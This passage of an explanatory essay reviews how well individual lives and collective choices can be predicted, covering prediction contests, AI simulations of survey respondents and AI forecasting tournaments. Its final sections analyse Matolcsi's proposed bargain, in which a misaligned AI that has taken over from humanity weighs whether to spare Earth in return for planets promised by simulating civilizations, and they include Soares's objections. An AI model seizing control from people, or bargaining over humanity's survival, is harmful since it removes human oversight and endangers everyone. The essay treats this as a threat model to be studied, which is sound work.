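Yan and Rahal object to calling any of this error irreducible without saying what information the modeler has. A longer questionnaire would have found Lola's neighbour, and a finer scale would have separated Hennessey from other children. They attribute the error to an imperfect model, badly measured outcomes, badly chosen or badly measured predictors, and true randomness. Only the error from true randomness is permanent, and they argue that nobody can measure it separately, so today's failures do not show how accurate predictions could become.

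Lundberg and colleagues agree with Yan and Rahal that the split between reducible and irreducible error depends on the task. They define irreducible error relative to the chosen variables, and say that changing the task can reduce it. The two groups differ more in what they expect. Lundberg and colleagues think low accuracy will be normal for predictions from long-running surveys, while Yan and Rahal suggest that life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict.

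Yan and Rahal are right that 0.19 is not a ceiling for all possible data, since one extra measurement can greatly improve a prediction, as it did for teenagers' heights. But new measurements cannot record events that have not happened yet. Someone studying Bella's family when she was nine could have recorded her father's health and estimated his chance of dying, but his death came later.

The objection also matters less to a modeler who has to decide by a deadline. Learning that people with better records could have forecast humanity's choice would not help Matolcsi's AI, so the relevant ceiling is how accurately that choice can be predicted from the information the AI has.

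Scientists can sometimes estimate how much of an outcome is due to chance without relying on failed predictions. If they understand a random process from other evidence, they can calculate how far it limits predictions, as they later did in a Dutch contest on predicting births.

### Predicting deaths in Denmark

One reply to the Fragile Families result is that a few thousand families are too few. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) used Danish government records on about six million people. The records include jobs, incomes, addresses and diagnoses, dated to the day. The researchers turned each event into a kind of sentence in an artificial language, so each life became a text. They trained a model called life2vec on these texts. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

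Savcisens and colleagues mainly tested whether life2vec could predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016, using records from the previous eight years. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, which was 11% better than the alternatives the researchers tried. They concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible, and contrasted this with the Fragile Families result.

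News reports often described the model as 78% accurate. That figure comes from a test sample with equal numbers of people who died and people who survived, so a coin toss would have scored 50%. In the real population, most people in this age group survive four years. Suppose 150 out of 10,000 die, and the model is right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It will correctly predict 117 deaths, but it will also predict death for 2,167 people who survive, so only about 5% of its predictions of death will be correct. As with Finley's tornadoes, always predicting the common outcome, in this case survival, would be right more often than the model, 98.5% of the time.

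Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported similar doubts. Salganik, who organized the Fragile Families Challenge, praised the new approach but said it was hard to determine exactly how well it performs because so few people in this age group die. The statistician Michael Ludkovski said that actuaries estimate each person's risk of death instead of predicting whether they will live or die. In the example above, a person with a warning is more than three times as likely to die as the average person. That is valuable to an insurer, but the person can infer little from it about whether they will be alive in four years.

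The Danish and American results are compatible because the tasks are so different. Knowing about a recent cancer diagnosis can help a great deal in predicting whether someone will die soon, while few facts about a nine-year-old help as much in predicting her grades at 15. Deaths can also be hard to predict when the question and the data change. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* used basic social and demographic facts to predict how long individuals would live, and its best model had an R-squared of 0.013. For most people, the model predicted an age at death between 76 and 82.

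### Predicting births in the Netherlands

*Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?* (Sivak and Stulp, 2026) describes a contest that tested more fairly whether more data help, by giving many teams both a detailed survey and a whole country's records. The teams had to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The 147 researchers who took part submitted 69 models for the survey and 11 for the government registers.

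The organizers scored the models with a measure called F1, which combines two shares. Recall is the share of new parents whom the model identified, and precision is the share of its predicted births that happened:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A perfect model scores 1. A model can't get a high score by predicting that nobody will have a child, because its recall would be zero.

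| | Government registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| People with known outcomes to learn from | about 4 million | 987 |
| Share of people who had a child | 15% | 22% |
| Recall of the best model | 64% | 66% |
| Precision of the best model | 55% | 91% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated highest possible F1 | 0.88 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.94 |

The comparison favors the survey, because a high F1 is easier to reach when a larger share of people have children. After adjusting for this, Sivak and colleagues got an F1 of 0.63 to 0.68 for the survey, with a wide margin of error because the test included only 395 people. But the register model, trained on about 4,000 times as many people, did no better. When the researchers tested both models on the same people, the register model's squared error was slightly larger.

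The survey's advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child, and when. Tax and housing records apparently contain little information about these plans. A model that used only the answers about intentions reached an F1 of 0.64, and 62% of the submitted models failed to beat it. When the researchers removed the intentions from two of the models, both became much worse, and no combination of the other answers made up for the loss.

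Training on more people and using newer methods helped little. Shrinking the register training set to the size of the survey lowered the best model's F1 only from 0.59 to 0.50, and most of the benefit of extra people came from the first 100,000. A version of life2vec and a large language model, both trained further on the Dutch registers, each scored 0.57, slightly below an ordinary method based on decision trees. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of new parents, and combining models did not help. But adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom both were available, so the two sources contained somewhat different information.

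Newer methods can improve predictions more on other tasks. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a language model trained on long-running surveys that predicts the next event in a person's life and the age at which it happens. The model got both right more than twice as often as the next-best model, but still only 35.3% of the time.

Sivak and colleagues estimated the highest possible F1 by simulating the luck involved in having a child. Imagine couples who all start trying in January 2021. To have a baby by the end of 2023, they have to conceive within about 27 months. If each has a 5% chance of conceiving in any month, then

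0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25,

so a quarter of them will fail by bad luck alone, even though all of them want a child equally and are equally fertile. The simulation drew on medical research for realistic chances, and added the risk of losing a pregnancy and births that result from failed contraception. It also assumed that people know what they want, never change their minds and act on it at once. The researchers then fitted a model to the simulated births. Its remaining errors came only from luck, so its score shows how well a modeler could do with full knowledge of people's ages, partners and intentions.

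The estimate could be too high or too low. Some of what the simulation treats as luck depends on genes and health, which a modeler could partly measure. But the simulation leaves out other kinds of luck, such as losing a job or meeting a new partner, so the real ceiling may be lower. The study's many authors, who include Yan and Rahal, accept the pair's point that only part of the estimated luck may be truly random. They add that removing the rest would require data that will probably never exist, such as what happens in individual cells during a particular month.

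Sivak and Stulp suggest that accuracy may have been modest because lives are inherently unpredictable. The simulation only partly supports this, because the best models fell well short of its limit on accuracy. To reach it, the survey model would have had to identify between 83% and 99% of new parents instead of 66%, without more false alarms. Better information about people's health, relationships and changing plans might close some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

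### From individual lives to collective decisions

A country's vote may be predictable even though a child's grades are not. Independent accidents, such as the death of Bella's father, largely cancel out in a large group. As Lundberg and colleagues point out, researchers can therefore estimate the group's average well even when its members differ greatly.

These contests do not show that totals are predictable either, because the organizers gave the teams enough outcomes to estimate the totals. The Dutch teams were told which of about four million people had a child between 2021 and 2023 before predicting the rest. If the pandemic had cut births by a fifth, the training data would have reflected the drop. The Fragile Families teams likewise had the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. Both groups had to predict individual outcomes, whereas someone forecasting a referendum has to predict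 the total without any votes to learn from.

An error that barely affects a score for individual predictions can matter greatly when predicting a total. Suppose a modeler gives each of a million people a 15% chance of having a child, but something makes all of them more cautious and the true chance is 13.5%. This error adds only about 0.0002 to an average squared error of 0.117, so it would be almost undetectable in a contest scored on individual predictions. But the predicted share of people who have a child is 1.5 percentage points too high, about 40 times the error that independent chance would typically cause.

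Researchers struggle to foresee shared changes of this kind, even in totals made up of millions of private choices. In a post about the Dutch contest, Sivak and Stulp note that long-term birth forecasts are uncertain and often miss changes, although Google searches helped to predict the fall in births after the pandemic began. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* adds that the usual explanations for falling birth rates cannot account for recent drops.

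Results about individuals matter more directly when a few people decide. If eight of nine judges are known to be evenly split, predicting the court's decision means predicting the ninth judge's vote. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that individuals may be easier to predict when an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide, or when very little time passes before the outcome. Both conditions hold for a judge with a long record who will rule next week, but neither holds for a case to be heard in 50 years, because it is far off and nobody knows which judges will hear it.

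The contests also mostly concerned things that happen to people. Landlords decide on evictions and employers on layoffs, and a couple who want a child may not conceive. Less can prevent people from keeping a promise once they have decided to keep it, at least if they have the means to pay. Choices may therefore be easier to predict than these outcomes, especially if the modeler can ask people what they intend. In the Dutch survey, only 12 of 337 women who had partners and did not expect another child had one within three years. But an AI deciding whether to trust a promise that falls due in several centuries cannot ask the people who will have to pay. It could ask people alive today what they would want their descendants to do, but those descendants may disagree.

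## What simulated people and AI forecasters have achieved

If a modeler cannot ask the people who will make a decision, it could try to imitate them. Developers train language models on so much human writing that the models can often guess how a stranger would answer a survey question. Some researchers have tested how much these guesses improve when a model gets more facts about a person. Others have tested whether newer models are better at forecasting real events. These tests give a first measure of how much accuracy improves with more data and computing power.

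### Imitating one person

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults in four steps:

1. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, which gave a transcript of about 6,500 words.
2. The participants answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also took a personality test, played games for money and took part in five experiments.
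3. The researchers put a person's transcript, survey answers or both into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They then asked it a question to which they had withheld the person's answer.
4. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again.

The last step is necessary because people are inconsistent. Someone who has "a great deal" of confidence in the press one week may have "only some" two weeks later, and no simulation can match both answers. Researchers therefore often divide a simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency. On this scale, the interview-based simulations of 2024 scored 85%, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026). The table gives results from a 2026 revision, in which Park and colleagues used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

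| Method of predicting the survey answers | Accuracy | Divided by people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Smaller model with the same facts, trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% | 95% |
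| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The scaled figures make the simulations look more impressive than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer already scores 75%. Simulations that use both the interview and the survey close about two thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency.

A good enough simulation could, however, score above 100% on the scale, because it can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose a woman answers yes to a question 90% of the time. Her answers on two occasions will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

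More data from the same person helped less and less. When Park and colleagues deleted four fifths of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Some of the accuracy also came from looking up answers in the transcripts. The researchers had removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but people had still mentioned the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions.

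### Choices people have not yet made

Most survey questions measure opinions that people already hold, not whether they would keep a promise when doing so requires a sacrifice. The games that Park and colleagues used come closer to measuring that. In the trust game, one player can send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The second player is in much the same position as humanity in Matolcsi's bargain, because the other party has already taken the risk.

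The two-hour interviews did not help predict what people would do in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations that used the interview and survey missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, while guessing the group average for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulated players were more likely than real people to choose what would earn them the most money. Training a model on other participants' choices cut the error to 0.24, but that model was too generous and gave nearly everyone the same answer. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how they act on them when money is at stake.

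Other researchers are more pessimistic about imitating individuals. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports a large study of "digital twins", language models that receive detailed information about a real person. The twins' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those of the real people (an R-squared of about 0.04). The twins were only slightly more accurate than the same model with no personal information, and their answers leaned towards stereotypes.

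Park and colleagues found the same fault when their model knew only a person's demographic facts. Its answers matched those of a generic simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, and those of the actual person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey, it matched the person 73% of the time and the generic simulation 64% of the time. Personal information probably helps most when the new question resembles something the person has already talked about, and few people have talked about giving planets to an AI.

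Some researchers train models on records of what people chose in experiments instead of describing each person in a prompt. Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur this way in 2025, and it predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models in nearly all the experiments they compared. Predicting how new participants will choose in a familiar experiment is easier than predicting choices in a new experiment, but Centaur also did well on some tasks that differed from those in its training. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a similar model called SOCRATES matched the spread of answers in unseen studies 26% better than the model it was built from.

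Simulations have been more successful at predicting how an average will change. In 2024 Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict fairly well which treatments in American survey experiments would have large effects, even in unpublished experiments that could not have been in its training data. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92.

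But the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times as large as the real ones. If a speech moved simulated voters by ten points, it might move real voters by two. Dividing every simulated effect by five would correct for this only if the exaggeration is about the same across experiments, and five experiments are too few to establish that.

### Adding simulated people up

A forecast of a vote can get individual voters wrong and still be accurate if the errors cancel. However, one model produces all the simulated voters, so they are likely to share its errors. Even with the interview and survey, the average simulated answer to a question missed the average real answer by 0.16 standard deviations, which is eight percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question. An ordinary poll of the same people would be much more accurate.

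*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* describes a simulation that needs no interviews. The researchers trained a language model on some survey questions and tested it on others from the same surveys. About 4.5% of the simulated answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographic facts. The language model's error was therefore 12% lower, but it would still be off by about 4.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

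Simulated people also divide along political lines more than real ones do. Park and colleagues found that the average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 for real people and 0.38 for the best simulation of them without extra training. This could be a serious fault when the question is new, because a simulation might confidently predict which party will take which side. Macy and colleagues found that chance can determine the sides parties take on an unfamiliar issue.

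### Experts and superforecasters

A forecaster can also estimate the probability of an event without simulating anyone. In the best-known study of how well humans do this, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over some twenty years. The experts did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple formulas, and their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

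Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led a team in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. They found that a small group of volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, did far better than the rest year after year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could separate events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

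Exceptional skill therefore made the horizon about five times as long. If a superintelligence could make it five times longer again, it would predict events about four years ahead as accurately as superforecasters predict events ten months ahead. Nobody knows whether this is possible, and a promise due in fifty years would still be far beyond that horizon.

There is little evidence on forecasts over decades. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published scores for forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise may therefore help with some slow-moving political questions and not others.

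### How AI forecasters caught up

An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that makes it search for news, consider past cases and state a probability. The best ones combine several models. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

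Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, projected in February that AI would overtake its Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. These are people it selects for their excellent records. In each season of its AI tournament, Metaculus compares a team of Pros with a team of the best bots. On a yes-or-no question that ends in "yes", the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability of "yes" ÷ Pros' probability of "yes").

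A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The last column of the table converts each average score into the probability a bot team would have given an event that happened, if the Pros had given it 70%. The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
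|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The bots closed nearly the whole gap in a year. Better models probably explain much of this. Longer reasoning also helps: in spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored better for all eight. Adding more forecasters helped only up to a point. In the summer, a team of the ten best bots nearly matched the Pros, but a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

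ForecastBench, a test run by a research group called the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a similar picture. It has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, while market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. ForecastBench converts a Brier score, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

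100 × (1 − √Brier score).

On ForecastBench's scale, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi AI's system had also moved ahead of them on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of judgment about one-off events. On 11 August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6, equivalent to Brier scores of about 0.055 and 0.060. The difference could easily be luck.

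In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison because the superforecasters made their predictions only once, in 2024, and on different questions from those the AI systems now answer. It adds that developers keep entering new systems, so one would eventually pass the human score by chance. These are fair objections to the claim that AI is ahead, but they don't account for how much AI has improved. In April 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the best AI still had a worse Brier score than superforecasters on market questions, at 0.059 compared with 0.039.

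On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winning AI beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them, though its developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that luck may have helped, because a cup has only about fifty questions. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

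### What the gains cover

Nearly all of these questions concern events within a few months. The Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon, and typical tournament questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter or whether a company will file to sell shares by March. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks humans are still better at forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly.

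AI forecasters also depend on what people already know. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that copying this figure would score about 71. When ForecastBench ran its own basic models without the market price, they scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, still worse than copying it. After allowing for the number of entries, Dominus found that none of the 527 had demonstrably beaten the market, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

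An AI deciding whether to trust humanity's promise would have no such price to start from. This would matter less for specialist systems than for the basic models, because specialist systems can do their own research. But news reports, like prices, contain the judgments of people who follow a subject closely, and there would be no reports on a decision centuries away.

The questions also favour forecasters who expect little to change. In the spring tournament 67% of yes-or-no questions ended in "no", and Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that the world usually changes slowly. Expecting little change can fail when something has no precedent. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving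 one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Some experts reply that events with a 5% chance should sometimes happen, and that all these errors about AI may be correlated and so count as one mistake.

Matolcsi's AI also needs a conditional forecast of whether humans would pay if they had kept control. About a year before Alexander's post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand them. The systems have probably improved since, but the experts Alexander spoke to still thought they were worse than superforecasters.

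The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System, or ViEWS, predicts how many people will die in armed conflicts in each country and in each square of a map. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a rival method, examines the ViEWS forecast for the border of Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The forecast closely resembled the deaths of the previous year, and a forecast that mostly repeats the past will miss new wars. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, and the rival method predicted that many in 8. Only 7 squares had more than seven deaths. A single example from a paper about a competing method is weak evidence of which method is better overall.

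ViEWS also runs competitions that make such copying less useful. In one, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths, so they got little credit for knowing where the fighting already was. In a later one, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), teams gave probabilities for different numbers of deaths. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), they submitted their forecasts by the end of June 2024 for the following twelve months. This meant nobody could adjust a model to fit what happened.

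### Whether scores are levelling off

The bots' progress against the Pros slowed in the summer of 2026, but the data cannot show whether they are approaching a limit. Their score changed by one point, which is less than the spring score's margin of error of 3.6 points on 99 questions. If future questions vary as much, measuring the score to within one point would take about 1,300 questions. A score near zero shows only that bots and Pros are about equally good, and both may be far from the best possible forecasts.

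A changing scale also makes ForecastBench scores hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to harder questions entering the pool. An AI's published score could therefore have levelled off over the same months even though the AI had improved.

The strongest evidence of a plateau comes from *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the forecasting company Vaticinus Research. The company analysed 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026. It reports that language models added almost nothing to the information already in the market price, and that larger models did no better, while superforecasters added much more. Nobody has reviewed the preprint independently, but if it is right, part of the apparent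 progress came from models learning to use the price well.

### One human history

However much computing power a forecaster has, there is only one human history to learn from, and in it no civilization has ever decided whether to keep a promise to an AI.

The shortage of cases matters even if promises turn out to be very reliable. To rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence, an AI would need 59 independent past promises of the right kind, all of them kept. If such promises failed 5% of the time, the chance that n of them were all kept would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence would take 299 kept promises and no broken ones.

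People who think societies are predictable can reply that a modeler can forecast a case without having seen an identical one. Engineers can predict whether a new bridge will stand because they have tested steel and concrete many times. Similarly, an AI could study thousands of debts, treaties, wills and amnesties, and learn how the chance that people honor them depends on how much they must give up, who benefits and whether anyone can punish a refusal.

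Some past promises resemble Matolcsi's bargain in important ways. In 2003 Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, gave up power in return for asylum in Nigeria. Three years later, after Liberia's new government asked for him and other countries pressed Nigeria, he was on his way to a war crimes trial. He had given up the power that might have protected him, and the people who wanted him tried were not the ones who had promised him asylum.

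But a government can keep one promise and break a similar one. Britain stopped repaying its First World War debts to the United States in 1934 and never resumed. It borrowed from the United States again in 1945 and finished repaying that loan in 2006. A modeler would have to explain the difference, and with so few large cases, many explanations could fit. Testing those explanations on small household debts would help only if governments and households break promises for the same reasons.

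The AI could also simulate a million versions of a future civilization and count how many pay. The count would be very precise for the simulations, but the real civilization could differ. If the simulated people were all a little too selfish, as in the money games, running another million versions would repeat the error.

### Checking a model against the past

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tests AI forecasters on Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilizations. Researchers can replay a game many times from the same saved position to see how often each result occurs, or change one thing and measure its effect. This lets them check whether an AI's probabilities are right, which they can't do with a single real event. However, an AI that forecasts Freeciv well may still misjudge real voters, because the game follows rules its designers wrote.

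Another option is to test a model on real past events it hasn't learned about. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that a language model's training data stops at a certain date, so researchers can ask it about later events whose outcomes they already know. They don't have to wait years for the answers, but they must keep the model away from any source that might reveal them. Alexander describes a more ambitious version as the ideal experiment, in which an AI that knows nothing of modern events has to forecast them.

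A model trained only on text from before 1900, for instance, could make thousands of forecasts about the twentieth century, but they would be far from independent. If it failed to predict the First World War, it would probably also be wrong about the Russian Revolution, the borders of Europe and much of what followed. The thousands of forecasts might therefore provide only a few dozen independent tests. There is also far less text from before 1900 than from today, so the model might fail because it had learned too little, even if the century was predictable.

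Researchers could make the tests more independent by using many small places. They could train a model on town councils in some countries and test it on councils elsewhere, or use it to predict which old charities still follow their founders' wishes. If its probabilities stayed accurate as the promises became older, larger and less like the training cases, that would be some reason to trust them beyond the tested cases. If the model were accurate for small towns but wrong for large cities, that would warn researchers that its accuracy might not extend to larger groups.

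### Telling a ceiling from a plateau

A ceiling on forecasting accuracy and a temporary plateau look the same on a chart of scores. To tell them apart, researchers could keep each generation of AI forecasters and give old and new ones the same documents about the same events, all more recent than any model's training data. If newer models kept improving at other tasks but not at these forecasts, they would probably be close to the most accurate forecasts those documents allow. Researchers could then add new information, such as private polls, and see whether the scores rose again.

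Researchers could also look for differences among events that had received the same forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, and 70 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.21, and its calibration gives no sign that a better forecast is possible. Then a new model gives 50 of the events a 90% chance and the other 50 a 50% chance, and 45 of the first group and 25 of the second happen. The score falls to 0.17, so 0.21 was not the best achievable. If many models built by different methods failed to find any such division, it would be more plausible that the remaining error came from missing information or chance.

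These measurements should also cover different lengths of time. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies side by side and lets readers sort them by time horizon. If researchers maintained such a collection for decades, they could see how quickly each group's advantage over the base rate disappears.

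The most informative experiment on whether an AI can predict if groups will keep their promises would use many separate groups of real people. Researchers could recruit 200 groups and have each promise to repay a stranger who takes a risk for its benefit. A year later, each group would receive some money and vote on whether to repay the stranger. Before the vote, an AI would forecast each group's decision from everything its members were willing to disclose.

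The researchers could compare the AI's score with the score from predicting the base rate for every group, and see how the AI's lead changed as it received more information or computing power. They could also vary the delay and the size of the payment, and replace some members before the vote so that the new members had to honour a promise they had not made. The sums would be tiny compared with the value of a planet, but the researchers could at least measure whether groups became harder to predict as keeping their word cost more.

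## How accurate a prediction must be before a promise is worth crediting

Nobody needs to be certain that the other side will keep a promise before relying on it. Suppose that relying on a promise gains g if the other side keeps it and loses c if they break it. If they keep it with probability p, relying on it pays on average when pg > (1 − p)c, which means

p > c ÷ (c + g).

A lender who risks $100 to earn $10 in interest needs a borrower who is more than 91% likely to repay, while someone who risks $10 to gain $100 needs only a 9% chance of success. Ukraine was closer to the lender's position in 1994. It gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for promises from Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders, and Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014.

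Matolcsi's bargain puts the AI in the easier position, because it risks one planet to gain ten. If it is in a simulation run by people who break the promise, it gains nothing, but it loses nothing either, because the simulated planet was never worth anything outside the simulation. That case therefore does not affect the decision. If the AI values every planet equally, sparing Earth pays when simulations with a kept promise make up more than 1/11 of the remaining cases. Let s be the chance that the AI is in a simulation, and q the chance that the people running it pay. The condition is then

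10sq > 1 − s, or q > (1 − s) ÷ 10s.

With even odds of being in a simulation, humanity has to keep its word only a little over 10% of the time. The table shows the required rate for other odds and payments. Matolcsi would pay two planets to an AI that permanently left only some of humanity alive and free.

| Chance of being in a simulation | Payment of 2 planets | Payment of 10 planets | Payment of 100 planets |
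|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 67% | 25% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | never enough | 40% | 4% |
| 10% | never enough | 90% | 9% |

A better forecast is useful to the AI only if it changes the decision. With even odds and a payment of ten planets, an AI that puts the chance of payment at 50% will spare Earth, and so will one that knows the true chance is 70%. The second has a better Brier score but gains nothing from it. Calibration matters near the threshold. An AI that estimates 5% when the true chance is 30% will refuse a bargain worth one planet on average, and one that estimates 30% when the true chance is 5% will accept a bargain that loses a quarter of a planet on average.

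A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that a young AI would not know whether humans would keep their promise, so it would put the chance at 50% and accept. The conclusion may be right, but ignorance alone does not justify 50%. Someone who knows nothing about a neighbour should still think it very unlikely that she will give her house to a stranger next year. The AI needs some reason to think the chance is above 10%.

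### Whether humanity would succeed, and whether it would then pay

To estimate its chance of being in a simulation, an AI must also forecast how often civilizations like ours succeed at alignment, that is, at building AI that shares their goals. One example in the discussion of Matolcsi's post supposes that half succeed, and that each success runs two simulations of a failure. There are then two simulated AIs for every real one that takes over, so an AI that cannot tell which kind it is should put its chance of being simulated at two thirds.

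More generally, let a be the share of civilizations that succeed and n the number of simulations each of them runs. Sparing Earth then pays when

q > (1 − a) ÷ 10an.

If only 1% of civilizations succeed and each of those runs two simulations, the right-hand side is about 5, which is higher than any probability can be. But if each runs 1,000 simulations, a 1% chance of payment is enough. Matolcsi therefore thinks that successful civilizations can make up for being rare by running more simulations or paying more for each.

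Nate Soares, who doubts the bargain, objects that the number of simulations should make no difference. He thinks a sensible AI would add up its gains and losses across all possible histories, weighting each history properly, and would not care how many copies of itself somebody runs. This hardly affects the calculation, because the formula contains only the total number of planets offered, 10n. A million simulations offering ten planets each use as many planets as one simulation offering ten million, and an AI of the kind Soares describes would value the two offers equally. Matolcsi would still run the million, in case the AI is less sophisticated and is swayed by the number of copies.

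The two forecasts are linked. The AI has to predict how a civilization that succeeded would treat its promises, but the only humanity it has observed is one that failed. Success might require unusual patience and cooperation, and people with those qualities might also be more likely to keep their word. Or it might require a strict world government that would not let anyone give planets to strangers, even to keep a promise.

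### Seventy-five coin tosses

Soares's main objection is that success might be rare. He explains this using the many-worlds view of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Giving humanity a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that it succeeds in 20% of the branches that start from today, because the outcome may already be settled without our knowing which way, like a coin that has landed under a cup. If humanity is going to fail, it may fail in almost every branch.

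Suppose that success would take 75 lucky coincidences, each with even odds. Only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would succeed. Soares calculated that the survivors could hardly buy a single star for the branches that failed, even if they gave up everything they owned. He later explained that he chose 75 because that is roughly where a star becomes too much to buy, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. He guessed that the share of successful branches is even smaller if we count only those whose people would regard themselves as the same people as those who died.

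Matolcsi replies that the world seems more chaotic than that. For example, a war could destroy Taiwan's chip factories and delay AI by years, or El Salvador could legalize genetic enhancement and produce better researchers. He also sees no reason to start counting from today, since a civilization that separated from ours 200 years ago would do just as well if it were similar enough to have thought of the same bargain.

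He also argues from Soares's own career, which depended on tiny accidents at Soares's conception. If accidents over the last 50 years could change humanity's chances by no more than one part in 2⁷⁵, Soares's whole working life could not have changed them by more than that, and he would do more good by buying mosquito nets. Soares answers that even if the outcome is settled, that is no reason to give up while we do not know what it is. But he agrees that 75 well-chosen coincidences, starting 50 years ago, would very likely be enough to save a doomed world, because they could change who was born. He is much less sure about 75 coincidences starting now.

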